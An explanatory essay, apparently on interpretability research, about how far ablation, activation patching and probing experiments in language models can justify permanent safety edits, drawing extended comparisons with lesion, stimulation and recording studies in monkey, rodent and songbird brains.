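# What causal interventions in neural networks can and cannot justify about safety edits

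## From finding a circuit to editing it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers try to work out which internal parts produce a given behavior and what each part contributes. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a behavior. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which they switch a part off, or overwrite its value, and see how the output changes.

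*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists modifying a model's internal mechanisms and editing its parameters to change its behavior among the field's goals. In safety work, an experiment may show that some part of a model matters to a dangerous behavior, and an engineer may then change that part permanently to remove the behavior. Such a lasting change is a safety edit. The experiment and the edit are different acts, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

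Several groups already work this way. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) explicitly assumes that a small subset of a model's neurons can effectively influence its safety-related behavior. Its method selects neurons whose activity differs sharply between harmful and harmless queries, then edits weights to carry safe behavior over to languages with little training data. The paper reports that earlier studies disagree about which kind of layer holds such neurons. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a procedure that selects important attention heads and removes "harm-inducing directions" from them. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses a circuit to decide which weights to rescale.

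### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Write r for the residual stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalization, the layer computes

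r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and hands r″ to the next layer. At any depth, then, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that begins "A scared, winged creature". At the word "creature", one head might bring in information from the adjectives so that the model can predict a suitable verb. The MLP works within a single position. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. If a head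 has brought "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", the MLP can combine the two into the name of the landmark.

Weights are the numbers that training has fixed. They determine how every head and neuron responds, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that these parts produce while processing one prompt. Overwriting an activation affects only the current run, while changing a weight affects every later run. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats the same heads and neurons as targets for both kinds of intervention. On any one prompt, the two can have identical effects. For example, zeroing a neuron's activation does the same as zeroing the weights through which it writes to the stream. But the weight change also applies to prompts that nobody tested. An engineer can get the same permanence without changing the weights by adding a step to the computation that alters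 the activation on every run.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose a certain neuron is active whenever a model refuses a request. The neuron may help cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may detect danger in the prompt and drive both the neuron and the refusal by separate routes. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by setting the neuron's value and checking whether the refusal changes, but not by observing the neuron, however many prompts they collect.

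The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced an operator called do to express this difference in probability notation. Let h be the neuron's activation. Then p(refusal | h = 0) is the share of refusals among prompts on which the neuron is silent without intervention, while p(refusal | do(h := 0)) is the share when a researcher forces the neuron to zero on every prompt and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts and refuses only the 50 that are dangerous. If the neuron is silent only on the harmless prompts, the first quantity is 0%. The second is 50% if an earlier layer drives refusal by another route, because the model still refuses the dangerous prompts with the neuron forced to zero. If refusal runs entirely through the neuron, the second is 0%.

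*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant instead of computing it, and leaves the functions for all other variables unchanged. A soft intervention computes the variable with a different function. Zeroing a neuron is a hard intervention, as a worked example in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes. Many weight edits are soft, because a neuron with rescaled weights still responds to its input, but differently. So the edit is often a different kind of intervention from the one used to locate the part.

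In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable there. If changing those activations changes refusal, they can say that intervening there has this effect under the tested conditions. They can't yet say that those activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The group also rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to the experiments. That seems fair, but an engineer who takes the stronger reading will still plan an edit based on it.

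### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behavior if the behavior cannot occur without it, and sufficient if activating it is enough to produce the behavior. Parker (2022) explains in *Neurobiological reduction* that laboratory researchers infer necessity when silencing a part abolishes the behavior, and sufficiency when activating the part produces it.

Even in a very small circuit, a neuron can be sufficient for another neuron's activity without being necessary for it. If neuron x₁ is the only input to neuron y, then x₁ is both necessary and sufficient for y's activity. If a second neuron x₂ can take over from x₁, then x₁ is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Similarly, if a model has two routes to the same dangerous answer, an edit to one route leaves the other open. In another of Parker's circuits, x₁ also excites three further neurons, and y responds only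 to the summed input of all four. Activating x₁ evokes y and blocking x₁ silences y, so an experimenter would call x₁ necessary and sufficient, even though x₁ cannot drive y without the other three.

There are examples in real brains too. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving a memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone planning experiments from those results alone could have missed that it is sufficient. Researchers who map human brain function once hoped that lesions would identify the necessary areas and activation studies the sufficient ones. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, they had to revise that hope because different systems can produce the same behavior, and there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient for a given behavior.

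Some neuroscientists would drop the words "necessary" and "sufficient." In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay observes that a brainstem structure "sufficient" for a mouse's cries still needs working lungs and vocal cords, and that researchers almost never know the full set of conditions a behavior depends on. She mentions a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to write "indispensable and inducing" instead. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reject that proposal, arguing that in genetics the phrase is shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment and was never meant in the logician's sense. The shorthand does no harm as long as researchers also state which inputs they tested, how they removed the component, and what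 else they held fixed.

Those conditions matter in networks too, although comparisons are easier to make there. A network's computation is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a part and compare the outputs. This shows the effect of that particular removal. The researcher still has to choose whether "without the part" means replacing its value with zero, an average or something else, and whether later layers should be free to react. Joshi and colleagues add that an experiment in which changing some parts changes the output does not show that only those parts can change it.

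### Four claims behind a safety edit

Anyone who proposes a safety edit on the strength of a located part is relying on up to four claims:

1. The part affects the behavior on the tested inputs.
2. An edit there changes the behavior on new inputs.
3. The capability is gone, not merely suppressed.
4. Other behavior stays intact and the change lasts.

In a hypothetical case, a team writes 200 English questions about making a family of toxins, and a model answers 180 of them correctly. When the team zeroes one attention head, the model answers only 10 correctly, so Claim 1 holds. The team then edits the head's weights and releases the model. Claim 2 fails when a user asks the same questions in Portuguese. The model answers them as well as it did before the edit, because on Portuguese prompts a different head carries the topic to the later layers.

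If the team also finds and edits that head, and the model then fails on every phrasing and in every language anyone tries, claim 2 holds, but claim 3 can still be false. The heads only moved information between positions. If the MLP layers still store the chemistry, further training on a few dozen examples may let the model retrieve it another way.

The team might instead remove the stored chemistry itself, so thoroughly that a user would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Claim 3 then holds, but Claim 4 fails if the same neurons were also used for medicine and the model can no longer tell a doctor how to treat a poisoning. Claim 4 also fails if the developer's next routine training update includes chemistry textbooks and the model relearns the material.

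An experiment that locates a part directly tests only claim 1, and each of the other claims needs its own test. The claims also depend on each other less than the example suggests, because editing experiments have shown that an edit can work at a place that no locating experiment identified.

### Brain methods and their counterparts

Neuroscientists have been locating parts of the brain and then intervening on them since the nineteenth century, and most of the methods used on neural networks have a counterpart in their work. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the two fields face the same gaps. In both, information can be present in a part without the system using it, and a part can have a causal effect while its function remains unknown.

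Recording in neuroscience corresponds to probing in interpretability. A neuroscientist records the activity of cells while an animal sees or does something, and an interpretability researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information from a model's activations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use a pond to illustrate why being able to recover information from a system doesn't show that the system represents it. If someone threw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

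Ablation, which removes or overwrites the activation of part of a network, corresponds to a brain lesion, where injury, disease or an experimenter destroys tissue. But ablation usually lasts only for a run, which makes it more like inactivation, the temporary silencing of tissue with a drug, cooling or light. A permanent weight edit is closer to surgery.

Stimulating a brain corresponds to steering a model, which means adding a direction (a fixed vector in activation space) to the residual stream while the model runs. In 1870, Fritsch and Hitzig electrically stimulated the brains of dogs and concluded that individual mental functions depend on circumscribed centers in the cortex (Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015, *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*). Both methods can show that a behavior can be induced from a certain place, but not that the system ordinarily produces it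 from there. In brains, such methods have sometimes given conflicting results about the same area.

Activation patching has no close counterpart in neuroscience. The researcher saves a network's activations on one prompt, say "The capital of France is", then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and swaps in the saved activations from one part of the network. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that part carried information that the model used. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares patching to optogenetics, which controls genetically selected neurons with light. Optogenetics can switch a population of cells on or off, but patching sets every unit in a part of the network to the exact value it had on another prompt. Krug and colleagues describe how hard it is to generate complex patterns of activity across scattered neurons, particularly in primates.

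### Where the comparison is weak

Neural networks are far easier to experiment on than brains, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. They can inspect every connection and its strength, and laboratories around the world can study the identical network. A neuroscientist records from a limited sample of cells, soon loses access to them, and finds different cells in the next animal. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with "perfect precision and accuracy". *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that the interventions are reversible, in ways that would be impossible or unethical in people.

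Brains also adapt to damage. Surviving cells can change their connections, so a brain tested a month after a lesion is a different system from the one that was injured. A model's weights don't adjust to an ablation unless someone trains the model again, although later parts of the model can still compensate for the ablated part within a single run.

These differences remove errors of measurement but not errors of inference, as Parker shows with circuits in which nothing is hidden. In one of them, neuron A inhibits neurons B and C, B also inhibits C, and C produces the behavior. With made-up numbers, suppose B = 10 − A and C = 20 − A − B. When A is 4, B is 6 and C is 10. Silencing A raises B to 10 and leaves C at 10. An experimenter with perfect control sees no change in the behavior and rules A out as a cause, although A inhibits C directly. If B is permanently removed, C is 16 when A is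 4, and silencing A raises it to 20, so the original measurement, though exact, no longer holds in the edited circuit.

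## When lesion, stimulation and recording disagree about the same brain area

Neuroscientists have recorded from, stimulated and silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) while monkeys performed nearly the same task, and the results conflict. LIP is a strip of cortex toward the back of the brain. Many of its neurons respond when something appears at a particular place in the visual field and when the monkey is about to look there. This makes LIP an obvious place to look for decisions that end in an eye movement.

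In the usual task, a monkey watches a patch of dots. Some move together, to the left or to the right, while the others move at random. Researchers make the task harder by lowering the coherence, which is the share of dots that move together. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and earns a drink for a correct answer.

### Recording and stimulating LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from 200 LIP neurons in two monkeys. A neuron's firing climbed steadily when the motion favored the target at its preferred location and fell when the motion favored the other target. Stronger motion made the slope steeper, and this whole pattern is what a running total of the evidence would produce.

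The team also recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion, and compared the two areas using a measure called choice probability. This measure uses trials on which the monkey saw exactly the same motion but made different choices. If one trial is drawn for each choice, choice probability is the chance of correctly telling which is which from the neuron's firing alone, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Based on the recordings alone, we would expect LIP to matter more to the decision than MT.

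Ten years earlier, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, had tested whether LIP activity influences the decision or only reflects it. They passed a weak current through the electrode at 24 sites in two monkeys, on a random half of the trials, while the dots were moving. The current made the monkeys choose the target at the stimulated neurons' preferred location slightly more often, by as much as an extra 2.1% coherence would have in one monkey and an extra 1.0% in the other. At 23 of the 24 sites, it also made them slower to choose the opposite target. The current never triggered an eye movement, and it did not change how fast the monkeys looked at a single target when there was nothing to decide, so it probably acted on the decision rather than the movement.

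Hanks and colleagues then used a standard model of decisions to work out what the current was doing. In the model, the brain keeps a total V that starts at zero. In each short interval Δt,

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + k·C·Δt + noise

where C is the coherence, positive for one direction and negative for the other, and k is a constant. The monkey makes one choice when V reaches an upper bound and the other choice when V reaches a lower bound. A current could make V grow faster, as if the dots moved more coherently, or it could give V a head start toward one bound. In the monkey that took part in both experiments, the effect of stimulating MT looked like faster growth, equivalent to 9.3% more coherence. The effect of stimulating LIP looked like a head start of about 17% of the distance to the bound. A head start changes the time of a decision more than its outcome, which fits the small effect on choices.

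This is good evidence that applying current at these sites can alter a decision, and the fit to the model is hard to dismiss. But the current also excites axons passing through a site, which can carry signals in both directions to other areas. Katz and colleagues raise this objection and add that mechanisms other than evidence accumulation could explain the stimulation effects.

### Silencing LIP

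Katz and colleagues tested whether the monkeys needed the recorded activity by infusing muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells for hours. Nearby electrodes confirmed that the cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion dropped by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it dropped by 3.7%, which the team could not distinguish from no change. The monkeys depended on MT, even though its activity was less correlated with their choices than LIP's.

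The drug in LIP did affect choices when the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward. They chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often. (Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite side of the visual field.) But according to *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, silencing LIP mainly shifts choices that monkeys make with their eyes, and has much less effect on choices they make by reaching.

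Katz and colleagues had always placed a target, never the moving stimulus, in the affected part of the visual field, and they suggested trying the stimulus there instead. Yang Zhou and David Freedman of the University of Chicago took up this question in 2019. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports that their monkeys made worse decisions about visual patterns while a drug silenced LIP and recovered when it wore off. Freedman's explanation is that LIP contributes more to interpreting what the monkey sees than to deciding where it will look, and that the 2016 experiment tested only the decision about where to look.

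Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected instead that silencing LIP does bias such decisions, but that the rest of the brain compensates before anyone measures the effect. They silenced more of LIP and tracked the monkeys' behavior from the first trial onward instead of averaging over a session.

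In each of four monkeys, the team first mapped the neurons that keep firing while the animal holds a planned eye movement in mind. The region containing these neurons was 6 to 10 millimeters long from front to back. The team then silenced as much of it as possible in one hemisphere. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give the neurons an engineered receptor that quiets them when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

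In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before, at nearly every level of difficulty. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the other side. The gap then narrowed and had almost disappeared by trial 500. This trend was statistically strong in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

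In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias at the start of a session also weakened over successive silencing sessions, which were more than three days apart. The team could not detect this in the monkey that received clozapine, but they had varied its dose between sessions, which may have hidden the change.

LIP did not recover during a session, since electrodes showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout. At the end of their sessions, an experimenter gave two monkeys a simpler test by offering them a piece of fruit on each side. They still strongly preferred the fruit on the unaffected side, although their bias in the trained task had faded. So the monkeys had compensated for the loss in the decisions they had been practicing, but not in all their decisions.

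### Explaining the earlier null result

Jeurissen and colleagues estimate that they silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as the two earlier groups. They suspect that many of the relevant neurons kept working in the earlier experiments, which weakened the effect and let neurons at the edge of the silenced tissue compensate sooner. They also note that Katz and colleagues used a display with large, conspicuous moving elements instead of dots. Monkeys may have been able to judge it at a glance, without accumulating evidence, in which case there would be little reason to expect LIP to matter.

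One session gives the argument about volume some support. Jeurissen and colleagues usually injected 20 microliters of muscimol, but in one monkey's fourth session they injected only 8, close to the 2016 study's average of 7.4, and saw no effect. But that monkey's bias had already been shrinking from session to session, so this is weak evidence.

The 2016 team had also looked for compensation. They tracked accuracy over successive groups of 40 trials and compared early sessions with late ones. In 13 sessions, they tested the monkeys while still infusing the drug. They found no sign of an early deficit that later disappeared. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the affected side to make it harder for the other hemisphere to compensate, and again saw no clear change. Larger doses did not have larger effects either. If compensation explains their result, it must have been almost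 immediate.

Compensation that fast may be possible. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) reports that suppressing MT neurons with light affected the monkeys' choices and confidence only transiently. Jeurissen and colleagues, who share several authors with that study, say the recovery happened within a single trial. The light reached only small clusters of cells, whereas the muscimol in the 2016 study silenced a region about 5 millimeters across and greatly impaired the monkeys. So the extent of silencing seems to matter in MT too. For LIP, Jeurissen and colleagues probably have the best account of the conflicting results, but the difference in displays could explain part of the 2016 null result without any compensation.

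The researchers could not tell which tissue had taken over. The candidates include the remaining parts of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, and frontal areas whose neurons respond similarly.

### When silencing does more harm than removal

Silencing a brain area can also mislead in the opposite direction, by abolishing a behavior that the animal can perform well without that area. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found one example in rats and another in songbirds, reported in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*.

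The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each using its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier experiments by Kawai and colleagues, in the same laboratory, had shown that rats keep this skill after lesions destroy their motor cortex. But Otchy and colleagues found that injecting a tiny amount of muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted the movements and sharply reduced the success rate. The drug reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had destroyed.

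The team found the discrepancy by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work at Harvard, damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely with a toxin. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly without having practiced since the damage.

Stimulation had the same effect as silencing. In five other rats, the researchers used light to activate the motor cortex during the task. The light was too weak to move a resting rat, but it still disrupted the sequence. Both methods disturb the brain suddenly, so they can share the same error, and their agreement is not enough to conclude that the motor cortex produces the skill.

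In zebra finches, the team could trace the disturbance from a small area called Nif into HVC, which is essential for song and probably generates its timing. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which began singing again two days after surgery with much the same songs as before. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif instead. They sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC.

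They then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, background activity in HVC collapsed at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds sang again after a little more than an hour on average. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day their songs were normal. Damaging Nif and silencing it therefore have similar immediate effects. Earlier lesion studies had missed this because birds do not sing for a day or two after ordinary surgery, and by then HVC has recovered.

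Otchy and colleagues reproduced the sequence of events in a computer model, in which HVC is a chain of neurons that activate one another in order:

1. Input from Nif helps the neurons in the chain reach the threshold at which they fire.
2. When that input suddenly stops, many neurons no longer reach the threshold, and activity slows down or dies out before the end of the song.
3. The neurons gradually become more excitable, for example by lowering their thresholds, until activity can run through the whole chain without Nif.

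Practice cannot explain the recovery in the real birds, because the timing of HVC activity during song returned mostly overnight.

Diaschisis is a loss of function in an undamaged part of the brain caused by damage to a distant part connected to it. HVC in these birds is an unusually clear example, because the researchers recorded both the failure and the recovery around the same cells. The same explanation is plausible for the rats but less certain, because nobody had mapped the circuits that produce the lever presses.

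### Substitutes, timing and the choice of task

The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both help to direct eye movements. Around 1980, Peter Schiller and colleagues found that monkeys recovered most of their ability to look at things after either area was removed, but that removing both caused a severe and lasting impairment. Someone who had removed only one area at a time could have concluded that neither mattered much.

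*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes a similar case in hearing. An experiment silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighboring region, the dorsal zone, first separately and then together. The large impairment in locating sounds that researchers often attribute to the primary auditory cortex appeared only when both regions were silenced.

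Even if two areas can compensate for each other, they may normally have different functions. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from LIP and the superior colliculus simultaneously, again while monkeys judged moving dots. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over many trials. But on single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down like a noisy running total, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts, usually just before the monkey chose. When the team silenced part of the colliculus, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side more slowly and less often. A model of their choices suggested that they needed about 32% more evidence before committing to that target, compared with about 7% more after an injection of salt water. The colliculus therefore seems to help end the decision, a role that the averaged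 recordings could not have revealed.

The result also depends on how an area is disabled. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, compare two sets of results on the human frontal eye field. People with permanent damage there are worse at holding back unwanted eye movements, but people get better at it when researchers briefly disrupt the same area with magnetic pulses through the skull. Such methods differ in what they damage as well as in how long their effects last. Surgically sucking out tissue usually also cuts nerve fibers that only pass through the area, whereas muscimol leaves those fibers working.

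In a 2011 study of memory in mice, Inbal Goshen and colleagues varied only how long they silenced part of the hippocampus. The mice had learned weeks earlier to fear a particular chamber. When the researchers used light to silence the area only while the mice were back in the chamber, the mice showed much less fear. When the researchers began half an hour earlier and continued through the test, the mice remembered the chamber normally. The longer silencing gave the brain time to switch to another way of retrieving the memory, apparently with more help from the frontal cortex.

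Small changes to a task can also change how much a lesion impairs performance. Slonina and colleagues give the example of animals trained to tell a rising tone from a falling one. If both tones cover the same range of pitches, damage to the auditory cortex severely impairs performance. If the ranges overlap only partly, the impairment is mild, because an animal can listen for the first or last pitch and ignore the direction. A researcher may believe both versions test the same ability.

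### Instructive and permissive roles

Motor cortex in the rats and Nif in the songbirds had what neuroscientists call a permissive role. A permissive area keeps other areas working normally, for example by supplying steady background excitation, but it does not supply the information the behavior requires. An instructive area supplies that information or carries out part of the computation. Suddenly silencing either kind can ruin a behavior, so the immediate effect does not distinguish them.

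Slonina and colleagues point out that behavior can recover after a permanent lesion even if the lost area was instructive, because other circuits can take over its role. Recovery therefore doesn't settle whether the area was instructive or permissive, though some researchers have treated it as a sign of a permissive role.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2023) introduces a three-stage test and applies it to the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to report faint visual patterns. The researchers had already found that destroying this area impaired the mice at first, but that they recovered substantially, though not completely, within about a week.

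In the first stage, light silenced the visual cortex on a third of the trials, and the mice did badly on those trials. In the second stage, the light stayed on for whole sessions of about an hour, six days in a row. By the first full day, the mice were doing about as well as they had with the light off. In the third stage, the researchers went back to silencing the cortex on a third of the trials, and within a day the mice did badly on those trials again.

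If the visual cortex were permissive, other areas should have adjusted during the second stage to working without it, as HVC did without Nif, and brief silencing in the third stage should no longer have done much harm. It still did, so Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex is instructive and that mice use it by default whenever it is available.

The other areas may have readjusted once the visual cortex was active again. The researchers argue against this because the cortex was also active every night between the long sessions. If the areas had readjusted overnight, the mice should have done badly at the start of each new session, but they did not. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the areas would readjust at similar speeds in both situations. The light suppressed only about three quarters of the cortex's activity, so the mice may also have learned to use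 the rest, but that cannot explain why mice that had lost the area altogether recovered.

The bias after silencing LIP faded, which fits either role for LIP. Other areas might have regained their normal activity, or they might have taken over some of LIP's work. Jeurissen and colleagues favor the second explanation, rerouting, but did not test the mechanism.

### What an effect and a null can establish

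Silencing an area can change a behavior even if that area does not perform the function, because the disturbance can stop another area from performing it. Recording from connected areas during the experiment can reveal this, as it did in the songbirds, and so can retesting the animal after it has had time to recover without practice.

A brain area can play a role even when silencing it changes nothing. As Jeurissen and colleagues write, "causation does not imply necessity." Before accepting a null result, a researcher should know how much of the relevant tissue was silent and what happened on the first trials, and should if possible also silence the areas likely to substitute for it at the same time.

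A claim about whether a brain area contributes to a behavior should specify the extent and timing of the intervention and the task, because the answer depends on all three. The 2016 experiments support the claim that silencing a region of LIP about 5 millimeters across for a couple of hours did not measurably impair two monkeys at judging conspicuous motion, but not the broader claim that LIP has no part in such decisions.

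The same caution applies to a language model. When a researcher zeroes an attention head, later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training, much as HVC suddenly lost its input from Nif. Those layers may fail for that reason alone, and because the model's weights are fixed, waiting a few days will not show whether the head was needed.

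## Recording evidence: what activity reveals and how widely it is spread

Recording doesn't change a network's activity, so later layers never receive the unfamiliar input that an ablation can produce. But recordings only show what information a part of the network carries, and whether an edit succeeds depends on what the rest of the network does with that information.

### How researchers train a probe

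Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the difference between true and false statements. The researcher collects 2,000 statements, half of them true, runs each one through the model and saves the activation vector h at one layer. The next step is to fit a linear probe, which converts h into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers. The constant b shifts this sum, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels, without changing the model's own weights. If the probe then classifies 95% of new statements correctly, the activations at that layer contain easily readable information about truth. The weights w also form a direction in activation space, but the probe's accuracy alone does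 not establish that this is the model's own direction for truth, or that it is the right place to edit the model.

Even a simple probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), some researchers assumed that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, and that only more complex probes risk picking up features it doesn't use. But a simple probe that sorts words into nouns and verbs may just memorize the words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this. Researchers give every word a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, memorization could explain much of the first one's success.

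Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that "predicted" the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers tested many spots without correcting for chance hits. Meloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

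These checks help establish that the information is present in the activations, but they don't show that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A low probe score is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too simple to find the information.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

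To test whether a model relies on the information a probe detects, Elazar and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Later experiments of this kind have found large differences between what a probe can detect and what affects the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It splits the probe's direction into features, which are simpler directions that a second network has extracted from the model's activations. It then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behavior is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered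 only to the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating the probe-only features still changed the probe's reading, so an engineer who used that probe to check an edit could see a large change and conclude that the edit had worked, even though the model's answers stayed almost the same.

Probes can also point to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in an image. These models turn pieces of the image into tokens and collect information for the answer in an extra token. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that contained objects affected the count, although a probe could read the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, a probe read the count from those tokens accurately, but patching them had little effect, which the paper attributes to attention no longer carrying information from them to the extra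 token.

In other cases, a probe works at the layer where intervention has the largest effect, but it also works at many other layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests a direction that separates visual from language inputs in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Intervening along this direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where a probe limited to that direction was 100% accurate. But the same probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, and a probe with access to the whole activation vector did about equally well at every layer.

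Information that a model encodes may also never reach its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, then whether the second causes the first. It finds that models can encode the correct causal direction even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it.

### Decision signals across the mouse brain

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The International Brain Laboratory trained 139 mice to turn a wheel left or right, depending on which side of a screen a striped pattern appeared. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas of 621,733 units, some of which include several neurons.

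The team could decode a mouse's choice from many of these areas during the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest signals came from the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum. But the choice usually matches the side of the pattern, so an area that only responds to the pattern would seem to predict the choice. The team therefore also tested single neurons while holding the pattern's side constant, and the firing of 4% of neurons still correlated with the choice. Signals related to movement were even more widespread, and the team could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of 201 areas.

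Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behavior. Recordings can't establish this, because they show that many areas carry the signal but not how many of those areas the mouse needs. The team itself notes that not all of the widespread activity before a movement is causally related to it, and that other groups have silenced areas with such signals without much effect on behavior.

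Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, compared recording and silencing directly in a similar task, in which mice could also hold the wheel still. Activity in most of the upper cortex predicted a movement just before it began. The researchers then used light to silence 52 sites, one at a time. Only silencing visual cortex or part of frontal cortex biased the choice between left and right, reducing choices toward the affected side by 35% and 22% respectively. The primary motor and somatosensory areas had the strongest signals of upcoming movement, but silencing them had only minor effects on whether the mice moved.

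Recording did predict some of these results. Silencing a site biased the choice more when the team could decode the visual pattern from that site more accurately. The recordings were therefore a good guide to causal importance for one variable and a poor guide for another, and only the silencing could show which was which. The researchers list redundancy between areas as a possible explanation for some of the weak effects.

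### Separating two decision signals in one area

A single area can contain both kinds of signal. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed recordings made in four monkeys before and after muscimol silenced the cells around the electrode. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots during recordings from MT, and the other two judged shapes during recordings from V4, a visual area that responds to form.

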